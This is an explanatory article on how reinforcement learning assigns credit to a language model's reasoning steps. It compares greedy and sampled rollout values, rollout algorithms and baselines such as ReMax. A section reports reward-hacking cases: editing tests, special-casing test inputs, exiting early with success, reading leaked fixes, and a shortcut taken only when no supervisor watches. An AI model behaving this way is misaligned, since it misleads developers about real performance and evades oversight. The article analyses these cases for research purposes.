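# When a language model estimates the value of its own reasoning steps: biases and exposure to reward hacking

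## How a model can estimate the value of its own reasoning steps

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by training it on its own attempts. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a verifier scores the answer, and an update makes the text of high-scoring answers more probable and the text of low-scoring answers less probable. For mathematics and programming, the verifier is usually a program that compares the final result with a known solution or runs tests. For less clear-cut tasks, it may be a second model or a written rubric. Researchers call the model under training the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The term *trained policy* distinguishes it from any other model involved.

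The score comes once, after the last token, and covers the whole response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a range from about 500 tokens for school-level problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. A single score doesn't show which steps were sound, since a wrong answer may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, and a right answer may contain a mistake that a later step happened to fix. This is called the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher quoted in *Stop Summation* (2025), described as "how to distribute the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved".

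A single finished answer cannot settle the matter, since credit is a comparison with how things would have gone after a different step in the same place. Text makes that comparison unusually cheap. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) divides an answer into "thoughts", self-contained reasoning steps whose ends the model marks as it writes, and treats the prompt plus the earlier thoughts as a full description of the state. That text is the *prefix*. A trainer can cut an answer at any step, feed the prefix back in and have a model write on from there. A continuation that runs to the end and receives a score is a *rollout*, and the model or decoding rule that writes it is the *completing policy*. When the trained policy completes its own prefixes, it estimates the value of its own steps. (Agents that act on websites or file systems are harder to rewind, as Zhang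 points out, because the text may not record everything about the environment that matters.)

### Value, advantage, baseline and critic

In an example prompt, a shop has 12 boxes of 6 pens, throws away 15 broken pens and divides the rest equally among 3 schools. The model must find how many pens each school gets. A correct answer has three steps: 12 × 6 = 72, then 72 − 15 = 57, then 57 ÷ 3 = 19. Suppose a weak model gets each step right with probability 0.6 and never recovers from an error. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for "19" and 0 for anything else.

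The *value* of a prefix is the final reward to expect from it, on average, under a stated completing policy. With $s_t$ for the prefix after $t$ steps, $\mu$ for the completing policy and $R$ for the final reward,

$$V^{\mu}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t, \mu\right].$$

If the model samples its continuations from its own probabilities, the bare prompt has value 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The value rises to 0.36 after a correct first step, 0.6 after a correct second step, and 1 after a correct third step. Any prefix that contains an error has value 0.

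The *advantage* of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, under the same completing policy:

$$A^{\mu}(a_t) = V^{\mu}(s_t) - V^{\mu}(s_{t-1}).$$

The step 72 − 15 = 57 has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24, and the incorrect step 72 − 15 = 67 has an advantage of 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. The two advantages cancel when weighted by how often the model takes each step, because 0.6 × 0.24 equals 0.4 × 0.36. This always happens when the trained policy completes its own prefixes by sampling, because the advantage measures a step against the policy's own average at that point. The three correct steps have advantages of 0.144, 0.24 and 0.4, which add up to 0.784, the difference between the prompt's value and 1.

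These numbers enter training through the policy gradient. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, describes each update as a direction multiplied by a weight:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} = \alpha\, w_t\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the trained policy and $\alpha$ for a small positive step size. The direction $g_t$ is the one in parameter space that makes step $a_t$ more likely. The weight $w_t$ sets how far to move, and whether forwards or backwards. Putting the raw final reward in that place works on average but gives noisy updates. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline*, a number $b(s)$ that reduces the noise and leaves the average update where it was:

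$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible steps sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. The argument requires $b(s)$ to be the same number for every step the model might take from $s$. The advantage formula meets this condition by using the value before the step as its baseline. For the pen answer's second step, that value is 0.36 whether the model goes on to write 57 or 67. The value after the step can't be the baseline because it depends on which step the model takes, and subtracting it from itself would leave every step with zero credit.

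A *critic* is a separate network that learns to predict value from the text of a prefix. Given the prompt and "12 × 6 = 72", an accurate critic for this weak model would output 0.36.

### Four ways to assign credit

The crudest method gives every step in an answer the same score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and applies the difference to every token of that answer. The standard version also rescales by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose one of four attempts at the pen problem is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so without rescaling, every token of the correct answer gets 0.75 and every token of the others gets −0.25, including a correct "12 × 6 = 72" that came before a mistake. A similar method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO),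 averages only the *other* answers' rewards, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer being scored. The scores become 1 and −1/3. Lambert shows that without GRPO's rescaling, the two methods' scores differ only by a constant factor, here 4/3.

GRPO and RLOO are both in current use. Xiaomi trained its two *MiMo-V2.6* models (2026) using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used RLOO with 8 attempts per task to train coding and office agents. These methods are called *critic-free* because they use the model's own scored answers in place of a critic.

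Uniform credit still moves the model towards higher verifier reward on average, because over many answers a sound step appears more often in successful answers than in failed ones. RLOO's version of the update is unbiased. The updates are noisy, though, and the noise grows with answer length. Zhang considers a single score per answer workable for ordinary reasoning but poor for agents that take up to a hundred turns or more. A group in which every answer fails also provides no learning signal. *InT* (2026) reports that on one curated set of Olympiad-level problems, more than 80 percent of groups contained no successful answer at the start of training.

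A learned critic gives each token its own score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a critic alongside the policy, typically as another copy of the language model. This uses more memory, and Lambert notes that there are no established best practices for learning a value function from a language model. A critic's mistakes also directly affect the policy updates. For example, if it outputs 0.5 both before and after the decisive step, that step gets no credit. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports that critics become much more accurate when their input includes other rollouts from the same prompt, labelled with their rewards. Without these rollouts, a critic has to infer from the prefix alone what the verifier rewards and how well the current policy reasons. A *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step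 instead of only the final answer, has much the same task.

Averaged *sampled rollouts* replace this prediction with a measurement. From a prefix $s$ the completing policy writes $K$ random continuations, the verifier scores them, and their mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates each intermediate value from only eight continuations from the exact state. In the pen example, the second step has a true advantage of 0.24. If each of the two values comes from eight independent rollouts, the standard deviation of their difference is also about 0.24, so a single estimate of that step's credit will quite often have the wrong sign. The estimate is unbiased, and its error shrinks as $K$ grows, but compute limits $K$ because every prefix examined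 needs $K$ more completions.

The remaining method reduces this computation to one completion per prefix. A *greedy rollout* takes the most probable token every time, so it is deterministic and repeating it would give the same completion. *MemPilot* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single answer per prefix, to train a policy that gathers evidence from an agent's stored history in several stages. After each stage, it stops the gathering, has the policy answer immediately, and scores the answer. It then multiplies the change in score from one stage to the next by a constant and adds the result to the GRPO advantage for that stage's tokens. Short answers and shared prefixes keep the extra computation small. The score measures how useful the evidence gathered so far is for answering immediately, but leaves out whatever a stage might contribute to later searches.

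### Why greedy and sampled values differ

A greedy rollout removes the sampling noise by changing the quantity it measures. In the pen example, the weak model prefers the right option at each of its three choices, though only by 0.6 to 0.4. If we treat each step as a single choice, greedy completion always arrives at 19.

| Prefix | Sampled value | Greedy value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.216 | 1 |
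| After 12 × 6 = 72 | 0.36 | 1 |
| After 72 − 15 = 57 | 0.6 | 1 |
| After 57 ÷ 3 = 19 | 1 | 1 |
| After any error | 0 | 0 |

Under greedy completion, each of the three correct steps has an advantage of 0, and a mistake at any step has an advantage of −1. The estimated value is already at its maximum at the prompt, so correct steps can't raise it, even though the model fails almost four times in five when it samples its steps.

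The error can also go the other way. Suppose that at some step a model has a 0.6 probability of choosing a method that always fails and a 0.4 probability of choosing one that always succeeds. Sampling gives this step a value of 0.4, but greedy completion gives it a value of 0 because it always chooses the failing method.

Suppose one possible step leads to this fork and another leads to the start of a three-choice chain like the pen problem. The fork has the higher sampled value, 0.4 against 0.216, but the chain has the higher greedy value, 1 against 0. The two estimators therefore rank the steps in opposite orders, and repeating the greedy rollouts would not change that.

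Both sets of values are correct, but for different policies. The greedy value of 1 is exact for a policy that always decodes greedily, and would be the right one to use if people only ever ran the model that way. But the policy gradient adjusts the probabilities from which the trained policy samples, and the usual training objective is the average reward of those samples. The greedy value is a biased estimate for that objective. The value before the step is subtracted only as a baseline, so an error in it doesn't change the average update, but an error in the value after the step changes which steps the update favours.

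### Reward hacking and the two senses of "amplify"

All four methods take the verifier's score as given, but this score is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true reward*, which is what the designers wanted. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of unit tests, which are a proxy for working code. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true reward stays flat or falls. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) lists known forms in programming tasks: deleting or modifying tests, treating the inputs the tests use as special cases, and exiting early with a success status.

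*MiMo-V2.6* documents another form of reward hacking. Xiaomi's training tasks include repairing old versions of public software, and the reward depends on passing tests. In one task, imports in pytest, a Python testing tool, broke on Windows. The agent installed a newer release of pytest that already contained the fix and read the repaired source code. A patch based on that code can pass the tests without showing that the agent could find the fault. *Coding or Cheating* describes a similar leak, in which a carelessly prepared environment may still contain the project's later version history, from which an agent can recover the fix. Xiaomi's team removed later versions from the task environments, cut network access, and used a dedicated agent to search for remaining exploits. During training, a grader also reset the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, and these hacks stayed below 2 percent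 of attempts.

People often say that training amplifies reward hacking. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* uses the word for models that stumbled on an exploit, were rewarded for it by the verifier, and then exploited it more. In that case, training worked as designed. The word can mean two things when applied to a *credit method*.

The value estimator may make a behaviour optimal even though the verifier alone would not favour it. Unbiased outcome-only credit, as in RLOO, trains the policy to increase the average verifier reward of its own samples. When step credit is estimated from completions by a different policy, training can increase a different quantity. If that quantity is highest at an exploit and the average verifier reward is not, the estimator has created the incentive to exploit. A better estimator would remove that incentive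 even if the verifier remained flawed.

The estimator may instead push the policy faster towards an exploit that the verifier already rewards. Outcome-only training would also get there, given enough time and enough attempts that happen to include the exploit. The flaw is then in the verifier, and a more accurate estimator may make things worse because it finds the rewarded step sooner. Speed still matters because a slower training run might end before the policy learns the exploit, and developers who audit samples at intervals have less time to catch a hack that spreads quickly.

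Finer credit does not necessarily amplify in either sense. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained small models on text versions of simple grid games with a visible reward and a hidden one. In one game, a shortcut loses visible points only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score is meant to capture safe behaviour whether or not one is. After GRPO training, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 visible points but only about 10 hidden ones. The untrained models had scored near the minimum and showed no such gap. The researchers also tried GiGPO, which adds step-level credit to GRPO by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state, and the policy converged on the same shortcut. They explain that the models never tried the safe route, so finer credit had no safe attempts to reinforce. GiGPO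 reuses the attempts already in the group and runs no fresh completions, greedy or sampled, so the result does not show whether estimating credit from the model's own fresh rollouts would have affected the shortcut.

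## Rollout algorithms and what their improvement guarantee covers

Before language models existed, game programmers chose moves by playing positions out to the end and scoring the results. In that setting, choosing moves this way provably never does worse, on average, than following the policy used to finish the games. Whether this guarantee helps when training a language model depends on which policy is used for comparison and what the score measures.

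### The algorithm and its origin in backgammon

The *rollout algorithm* takes a fixed completing policy and gets better decisions out of it without any retraining. Each decision takes four steps:

1. List the possible next actions.
2. Try each action and let the completing policy make all later decisions, up to the end.
3. Score each outcome. If chance plays a part, repeat the completion many times and average.
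4. Keep the action with the best score, then start again from the new position.

"Rollout" is a backgammon term for estimating a position's value by playing it out many times with different dice rolls. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) turned this into an algorithm for choosing moves. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, whose values often differ by only about 0.01 points, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more simulated games per move. Tesauro and Galperin ran the games in parallel on IBM supercomputers and dropped a move as soon as the statistics showed it was unlikely to be the best.

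The size of the gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin, because the theory guarantees an improvement but not how large it will be. One deliberately weakened network, about as good as a human beginner, lost an average of 0.65 points per game to the basic version of TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program. When the same network completed the games in a rollout, the resulting player lost only 0.02. Rollouts cut even a random player's average loss per move from 0.330 points to 0.131. Tesauro and Galperin also note that a deterministic task needs only one completion per action. Greedy text generation is deterministic.

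Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Wu applied the method to deterministic optimisation problems in 1997, and Bertsekas later developed it in several textbooks, including *Rollout, Policy Iteration, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In lecture slides, Bertsekas (2024) calls the completing policy the *base policy* and the improved decision rule the *rollout policy*.

### Greedy text generation as the completing policy

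Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, applied rollout to language models with greedy selection as the completing policy. An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, and they treat a transformer with a limited context window in the same way. No verifier is involved. The objective is the probability that the model itself gives to a whole text of $N$ words:

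$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid x_0) = \prod_{k=0}^{N-1} p(x_{k+1}\mid x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the text in the context window after $k$ words. Greedy selection maximises each factor separately, and a likely word now may force unlikely words later. Finding the most likely sequence exactly is intractable for a real vocabulary.

Rollout is a compromise. For each candidate text $y$ that adds one word to $x_k$, it multiplies the probability of that word by the probability of everything greedy selection would write afterwards, and it keeps the candidate with the highest product:

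$$r(x_k) = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y\mid x_k)\,P^{g}_{k+1}(y).$$

Here $P^{g}_{k+1}(y)$ is the probability of the greedy continuation from $y$ to the end.

One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows the effect. A model's vocabulary has two words, A and B. After A, the next word is A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. After B, the next word is always A. The text starts with A, and the model must write four more words. Greedy selection writes A A A A, which has probability 0.55⁴, or about 0.09. Rollout compares this with B followed by the greedy continuation A A A, which has probability 0.45 × 0.55², or about 0.14, so it writes B. The same comparison two words later selects B again. The final text, B A B A, has probability 0.45², or about 0.20.

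Li and Bertsekas prove by induction, working backwards from the end, that rollout never produces a less likely text than greedy selection. Write $P^{r}_k(x)$ for the probability of what the rollout policy writes from text $x$ onwards, and $g(x)$ for the greedy choice. After the last word nothing remains to write, so both probabilities are 1. Now assume that rollout does at least as well as greedy selection from every text at time $k+1$. Then at time $k$

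$$P^{r}_k(x) = p(r(x)\mid x)\,P^{r}_{k+1}(r(x)) \;\ge\; p(r(x)\mid x)\,P^{g}_{k+1}(r(x)) \;\ge\; p(g(x)\mid x)\,P^{g}_{k+1}(g(x)) = P^{g}_k(x).$$

The first inequality is the induction assumption. The second holds because rollout picked the candidate with the highest product and the greedy word was one of the candidates. A rollout that tries only the ten most probable words keeps the guarantee because the greedy word is always among them. A *truncated* rollout, which stops each completion after a few words to save computation, loses the guarantee, though Li and Bertsekas expect deterioration to be rare.

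Rollout never does worse than greedy selection, but its result can still be far from the best. Suppose there is a third word, C, which always repeats itself. After A the model writes A with probability 0.55 and B with 0.45, and after B it writes A with probability 0.55 and C with 0.45. For ten words after an initial A, the most likely text is B followed by nine Cs, with probability 0.45², or about 0.20. Greedy selection writes ten As, which have probability 0.0025. Rollout also writes ten As, because when it tries B, greedy selection goes straight back to A, and the resulting text is less likely than ten As.

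A second round of rollout, called *double rollout*, fixes this by using the first-round rollout policy to complete the text after each candidate. The first-round policy never reaches B from A, but if it starts after B with several words left to write, it chooses C. The second round therefore finds the full 0.20 reachable through B and selects B. Li and Bertsekas show that enough rounds always lead to the most likely sequence, but each round multiplies the computation by roughly the number of candidates times the length of the text.

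Li and Bertsekas tested one or two rounds of rollout. On 50 randomly generated Markov chains with 100 states each, whose optimum they could compute, one round closed roughly 60 to 90 percent of the gap between greedy selection and the optimum, measured in average probability per step. They also fine-tuned a GPT model with 124 million parameters on the writings of the novelist James Michener and had it continue 20 opening sentences for 200 words. Rollout over the ten most probable words gave a more likely text in all 20 cases, as did a version that looked only ten words ahead. They add that it is unclear whether, or when, a more likely text is a better one.

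The same induction works for a final reward. For any completing policy $\mu$, a policy $\mu'$ that takes the step with the highest value $V^{\mu}$ at every prefix satisfies

$$V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^{\mu}(s)\quad\text{for every prefix } s.$$

This is the *policy-improvement theorem*. It requires the compared numbers to be the values of an actual policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that one-step lookahead from an arbitrary value function, such as the output of an inaccurate critic, has no such guarantee. Real completions have an advantage over a critic here because they come from an actual policy. This includes greedy completions, since greedy decoding is a policy.

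### How advantages add up over one answer

Training rarely produces a policy that takes the best step everywhere. It changes probabilities at many prefixes, improving some and worsening others, so trainers need a way to add up the effects. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved a formula for this, now called the *performance-difference lemma*, for long-running tasks in which later rewards count for less. For a finite answer with one score at the end, the proof takes only a few lines.

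Fix a completing policy $\mu$ and take any answer with steps $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and final reward $R$. In the sum of the steps' advantages, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}(a_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^{\mu}(s_t)-V^{\mu}(s_{t-1})\right] = V^{\mu}(s_T)-V^{\mu}(s_0) = R - V^{\mu}(s_0).$$

The last step holds because a finished answer has nothing left to complete, so its value is its reward. In the pen problem, the correct answer's advantages add up to 0.784, which is its reward of 1 minus the prompt's sampled value of 0.216. For an answer that goes wrong at the second step, the sampled advantages are 0.144, −0.36 and 0, which add up to −0.216. With greedy completions, the same incorrect answer has advantages of 0, −1 and 0, which add up to −1 because the greedy value of the prompt is 1.

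Averaging over the answers that some policy $\pi$ writes gives the lemma, with $J$ for the average final reward on the prompt:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}(a_t)\right].$$

The policy $\pi$ generates the answers, and each of its steps has an advantage measured under $\mu$. If the average advantage of these steps is non-negative at every prefix, $\pi$ is at least as good as $\mu$, by the policy-improvement theorem. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out a weaker sufficient condition, that the average be non-negative over the states the new policy actually visits. In the paper's system, one model proposes several actions per turn and a second, stronger model picks one. The second model never computes a value, so the condition may or may not hold, but success rates on terminal tasks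 rose by 5 to 10 percent.

The telescoping sum also limits how an estimator can create exploits. All answers to a prompt share the same $V^{\mu}(s_0)$, so their summed advantages rank them exactly as the verifier does, whichever policy wrote the completions. Similarly, the advantage of step $t$ plus all later advantages equals $R - V^{\mu}(s_{t-1})$, where $R$ is the final reward and $V^{\mu}(s_{t-1})$ is a valid baseline because it was fixed before the step. Crediting each step with this whole sum therefore gives an unbiased update towards the verifier's reward, even if the completions are greedy.

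The bias appears when each step is credited only with its own advantage and the policy that completes the rollouts differs from the policy being trained. The advantages of later steps then no longer average to zero, so leaving them out changes the direction of the update, which is how an estimator can create an exploit.

### Why updates have to be small

The lemma is hard to apply in practice because it averages over answers from the new policy, and before an update a trainer has answers only from the old one. An update can therefore look good on the prefixes in the data but do harm on prefixes that the data hardly cover.

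Suppose a policy uses a familiar method in 99 percent of its answers and succeeds half the time. In the other 1 percent it uses a rare method and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.501, so choosing the rare method has an advantage of 0.099. Suppose training then produces a second policy that always chooses the rare method but always goes wrong afterwards, because there were few examples to learn from. Measured on the old policy's answers, the second policy seems better. It gains 0.099 at the first choice and loses 0.6 after the rare method is chosen, which happens in only 1 percent of those answers, so the total is 0.099 − 0.006 = 0.093. But switching to it fully lowers the average reward from 0.501 to 0.

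Kakade and Langford's remedy is to mix the two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

At each step, the new policy follows the proposal $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy $\pi$ otherwise. In the example, the average reward changes by exactly $0.093\,\alpha - 0.594\,\alpha^2$. The first term is the gain measured on the old policy's answers. The second is the loss from reaching the badly learned prefix more often and then following the proposal there too. The change is positive for $\alpha$ below about 0.16 and peaks at about 0.004 when $\alpha$ is near 0.08.

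The general bound has the same shape. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the proposal's average advantage over the old policy's states and $\varepsilon$ the largest absolute value that its expected advantage takes in any state. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

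With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and a positive $\mathbb{A}$, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R_{\max}$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R_{\max}$. *Conservative policy iteration* repeats this calculation. Each round, it obtains a proposal, restarts from a range of states to estimate $\mathbb{A}$, stops if the estimate is small, and otherwise mixes a little of the proposal into the current policy. Some recent methods that restart language models from intermediate steps build directly on this algorithm.

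*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* traces PPO and GRPO back to the same framework. In language-model training, the penalty for large steps grows quickly with length. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound for answers of up to $T$ tokens without discounting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is

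$$2\,T(T-1)\,D^2,$$

where $D$ is the largest share of next-token probability that the update moves at any prefix. For 1,000 tokens, the penalty exceeds the whole range of the reward once $D$ passes about 0.0007. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call such quadratic bounds vacuous for long tasks and derive others that grow more slowly.

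Standard training controls the step size only roughly. PPO stops rewarding a change once a sampled token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set percentage, often 20. Qi and colleagues note that a token can drop from 0.99 to 0.80 without triggering this limit, even though this moves 19 percentage points of probability. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 does trigger it.

Small policy updates also protect sampled values much better than greedy ones. Suppose a reasoning step has two options, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and only the first leads to a correct answer. An update that swaps the two probabilities moves only 2 percent of the distribution and lowers the sampled value from 0.51 to 0.49, but the greedy value drops from 1 to 0. The bounds limit how far the sampled policy moves, and even a tiny movement can replace the entire greedy completion.

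### Improvement over which policy, and in which reward

If rollout uses greedy completions, the policy-improvement theorem guarantees a result at least as good as greedy decoding, but sampling from the same model may do better than rollout. Suppose a problem requires two choices in a row, and the correct option each time is the less probable one, with probability 0.4. Sampling succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while greedy decoding always fails. Rollout tries both options for the first choice, and both end in failure because the greedy completion picks the wrong second option. If rollout breaks this tie in favour of the more probable option, it fails too. The guarantee still holds because rollout does no worse than greedy decoding.

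Training on greedy values can even lower the sampled average. In the previous section, the fork had a sampled value of 0.4 and a greedy value of 0, while the three-choice chain had a sampled value of 0.216 and a greedy value of 1. A policy that enters each half the time averages 0.308. If an update moves all the probability to the chain because its greedy value is higher, greedy decoding succeeds every time, but the sampled average falls to 0.216 until further training makes the steps within the chain more reliable.

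When the trained policy completes its own prefixes by sampling, the theorem does apply to the sampled policy, but only if the values are exact. Kakade and Langford quote a standard result that if value estimates are off by up to $\varepsilon$, choosing the apparently best action can lower performance by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An average of a few rollouts can easily be off by enough to matter. Policy-gradient training also differs from rollout, which tries every candidate and takes the best. Training assigns credit only to the steps the model happened to sample, then adjusts a network whose parameters affect all prefixes at once.

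These proofs assume nothing about the reward except that it can be computed, so with a flawed verifier the guarantee applies to the proxy reward. Suppose the verifier for the pen problem accepts any answer that contains the number 19. After "12 × 6 = 72", the weak model could subtract correctly, a step with a sampled value of 0.6 under honest completions. It could also write "the result is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" and stop, which has a value of 1. Rollout chooses the list, so the proxy reward improves as the theorem guarantees, but the model no longer solves the problem.

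The exploit existed before the value estimates were used, because the verifier already rewarded the list. But the estimates identify the step that secures the reward, so the rollout algorithm will find such a step on its first attempt if it is among the candidates, even if the model assigns it a very low probability. Training can't find the step until the model samples it.

### Exact rollouts as a training reward

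A study of ventilation control shows that a trained model can differ greatly from what the guarantee covers, even when the completions contain no noise. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026, *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, to run the ventilation of a simulated four-zone office in Tokyo. Every five minutes, the model reads temperatures and CO₂ levels as text and sets seven controls, including dampers, a cooling valve and a fan.

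To score a proposed setting, they restored the simulator to a saved state, applied the setting for five minutes and let another controller run the building until the end of the day. That controller was a small neural network they had trained earlier and then frozen, using TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous controls. The simulator and the frozen controller are deterministic, so one run gives the exact value of the setting under that controller. The language model never controlled the rest of the day itself during training, so its reward measured one of its decisions followed by a more capable controller's decisions.

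They had first considered using TD3's own critic, which would have needed much less computation. In an audit of 470 proposed settings from 30 states, the critic's estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the exact returns. Most of that agreement came from differences between states, such as the time of day. GRPO-style training compares settings within a state, and there the critic picked the best setting in only 7 of the 30 cases. A high overall correlation therefore doesn't show that a value estimator assigns credit well within a state.

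Shioda and colleagues state that their reward would guarantee improvement if, at every state and decision time, the new policy's average action were worth at least as much as TD3's action. They decline to claim this guarantee for the trained model. The condition refers to the simulator's full state, but the model sees only part of it, and training on 30 prompts cannot establish that the condition holds in every state the model will meet in use.

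The measurements also show that the condition failed during training. In the early, middle and late parts of the 200-step run, the sampled settings scored on average 0.49, 0.57 and 0.54 below TD3's own choice. When the language model controlled the building alone for five simulated days, it used 440.7 kWh of electricity before training and 443.6 kWh after, compared with 417.2 kWh for a conventional rule-based controller. The share of time within the comfortable temperature range fell from 83.0 to 79.8 percent. This was a single run, and the researchers do not rule out that longer training or more samples would help. They suspect that the model could not predict the effects of its commands, so it rarely proposed settings good enough to reinforce.

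They also point out that even an exact rollout will reinforce the wrong trade-off if the reward's fixed weights for comfort, CO₂ and electricity are wrong. For that reason, they judged the controllers on electricity, temperature and CO₂ separately.

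## Self-critical training and ReMax, where the greedy answer is only a baseline

Greedy answers were first used in training text generators as a baseline, where their bias does no harm. The model writes one answer by sampling and another by greedy decoding. The trainer scores both and uses the greedy score as the baseline for the sampled answer. The model still completes the sampled answer, which receives its own reward, so the greedy score never replaces that reward.

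### From image captions to language models

The method began with Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Captioning models at the time learned to predict human captions word by word, but researchers judged them by metrics such as CIDEr, which compares a finished caption with several human ones. Self-critical training optimised the metric directly. For an image $x$, the model samples a caption $y$ and also writes its greedy caption $y^{g}$. The update is

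$$\hat g = \left[R(y) - R(y^{g})\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the CIDEr score. A sampled caption becomes more probable only if it beats the one the model would give when decoding greedily. On the public test server for MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, this raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, used a similar baseline for route planning, taking the greedy route from a frozen copy of the best model so far. After each round of training, they replaced the copy only if the current model did significantly better on 10,000 separate problems. On tours through 100 points, the trained model's greedy routes were 4.53 percent longer than the optimum, compared with 6.90 percent for an earlier learned method. Kool and colleagues attribute the gain to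 both their network and the baseline. Training rewarded shorter routes, which is exactly what users want, so there was no gap between proxy and true reward to exploit.

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. The name combines REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with argmax, the operation that picks the most probable token. The update rule is the same as for captions, with the reward model's score as $R$. The score of one extra greedy answer per prompt replaces PPO's critic as the baseline.

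Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with ReMax was about 2.1 times as fast as with PPO, and both methods reached an average reward of 5.13. GPT-4 chose the ReMax model's answer over the PPO model's on 63.6 percent of 805 test questions. Li, Xu and colleagues put the memory saving at about half in the 2023 version of their paper and at 46 percent in the conference version (2024).

The ReMax model's answers were also longer, with an average length of 178, compared with 132 for PPO and 90 before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is a bias in the reward model's training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since PPO reached the same reward with shorter answers. Li and colleagues say that ReMax does not solve reward hacking, but suggest that an efficient optimiser helps developers find such problems sooner. Learned reward models can still be exploited.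 In one 2026 run by Qi and colleagues, the learned reward rose from 51.32 at step 150 to 70.27 at step 450, while scores on a separate benchmark of answer quality fell.

Most trainers now use the average reward of several sampled answers as the baseline, instead of the reward of a greedy answer. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) sampled five captions per image and compared each caption's score with the mean score of the other four. The gradient became less noisy, and CIDEr rose on all four architectures tested, from 126.6 to 129.6 on a transformer. A single sampled caption was a slightly worse baseline than the greedy one. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues) applied this leave-one-out average to language models as RLOO.

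Even captioning research has begun to replace self-critical training, with *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) using GRPO instead. An overview in *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) covers PPO's critic, GRPO's group average and REINFORCE++'s batch average, but no greedy baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends starting with plain GRPO and describes the expected difference from RLOO as modest. ReMax still appears in technical comparisons, such as the one in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025).

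### Why a wrong baseline does no harm on average

As proved earlier, a baseline $b$ fixed before a step adds nothing to the average update, because the probabilities of the possible steps always sum to 1. This holds at every prefix, so it also holds for a whole answer in which each step's weight is $R - b(s_{t-1})$. The score of the complete greedy answer depends only on the prompt, which is the shortest prefix. The greedy answer changes as the model changes, but its score is constant within any one update.

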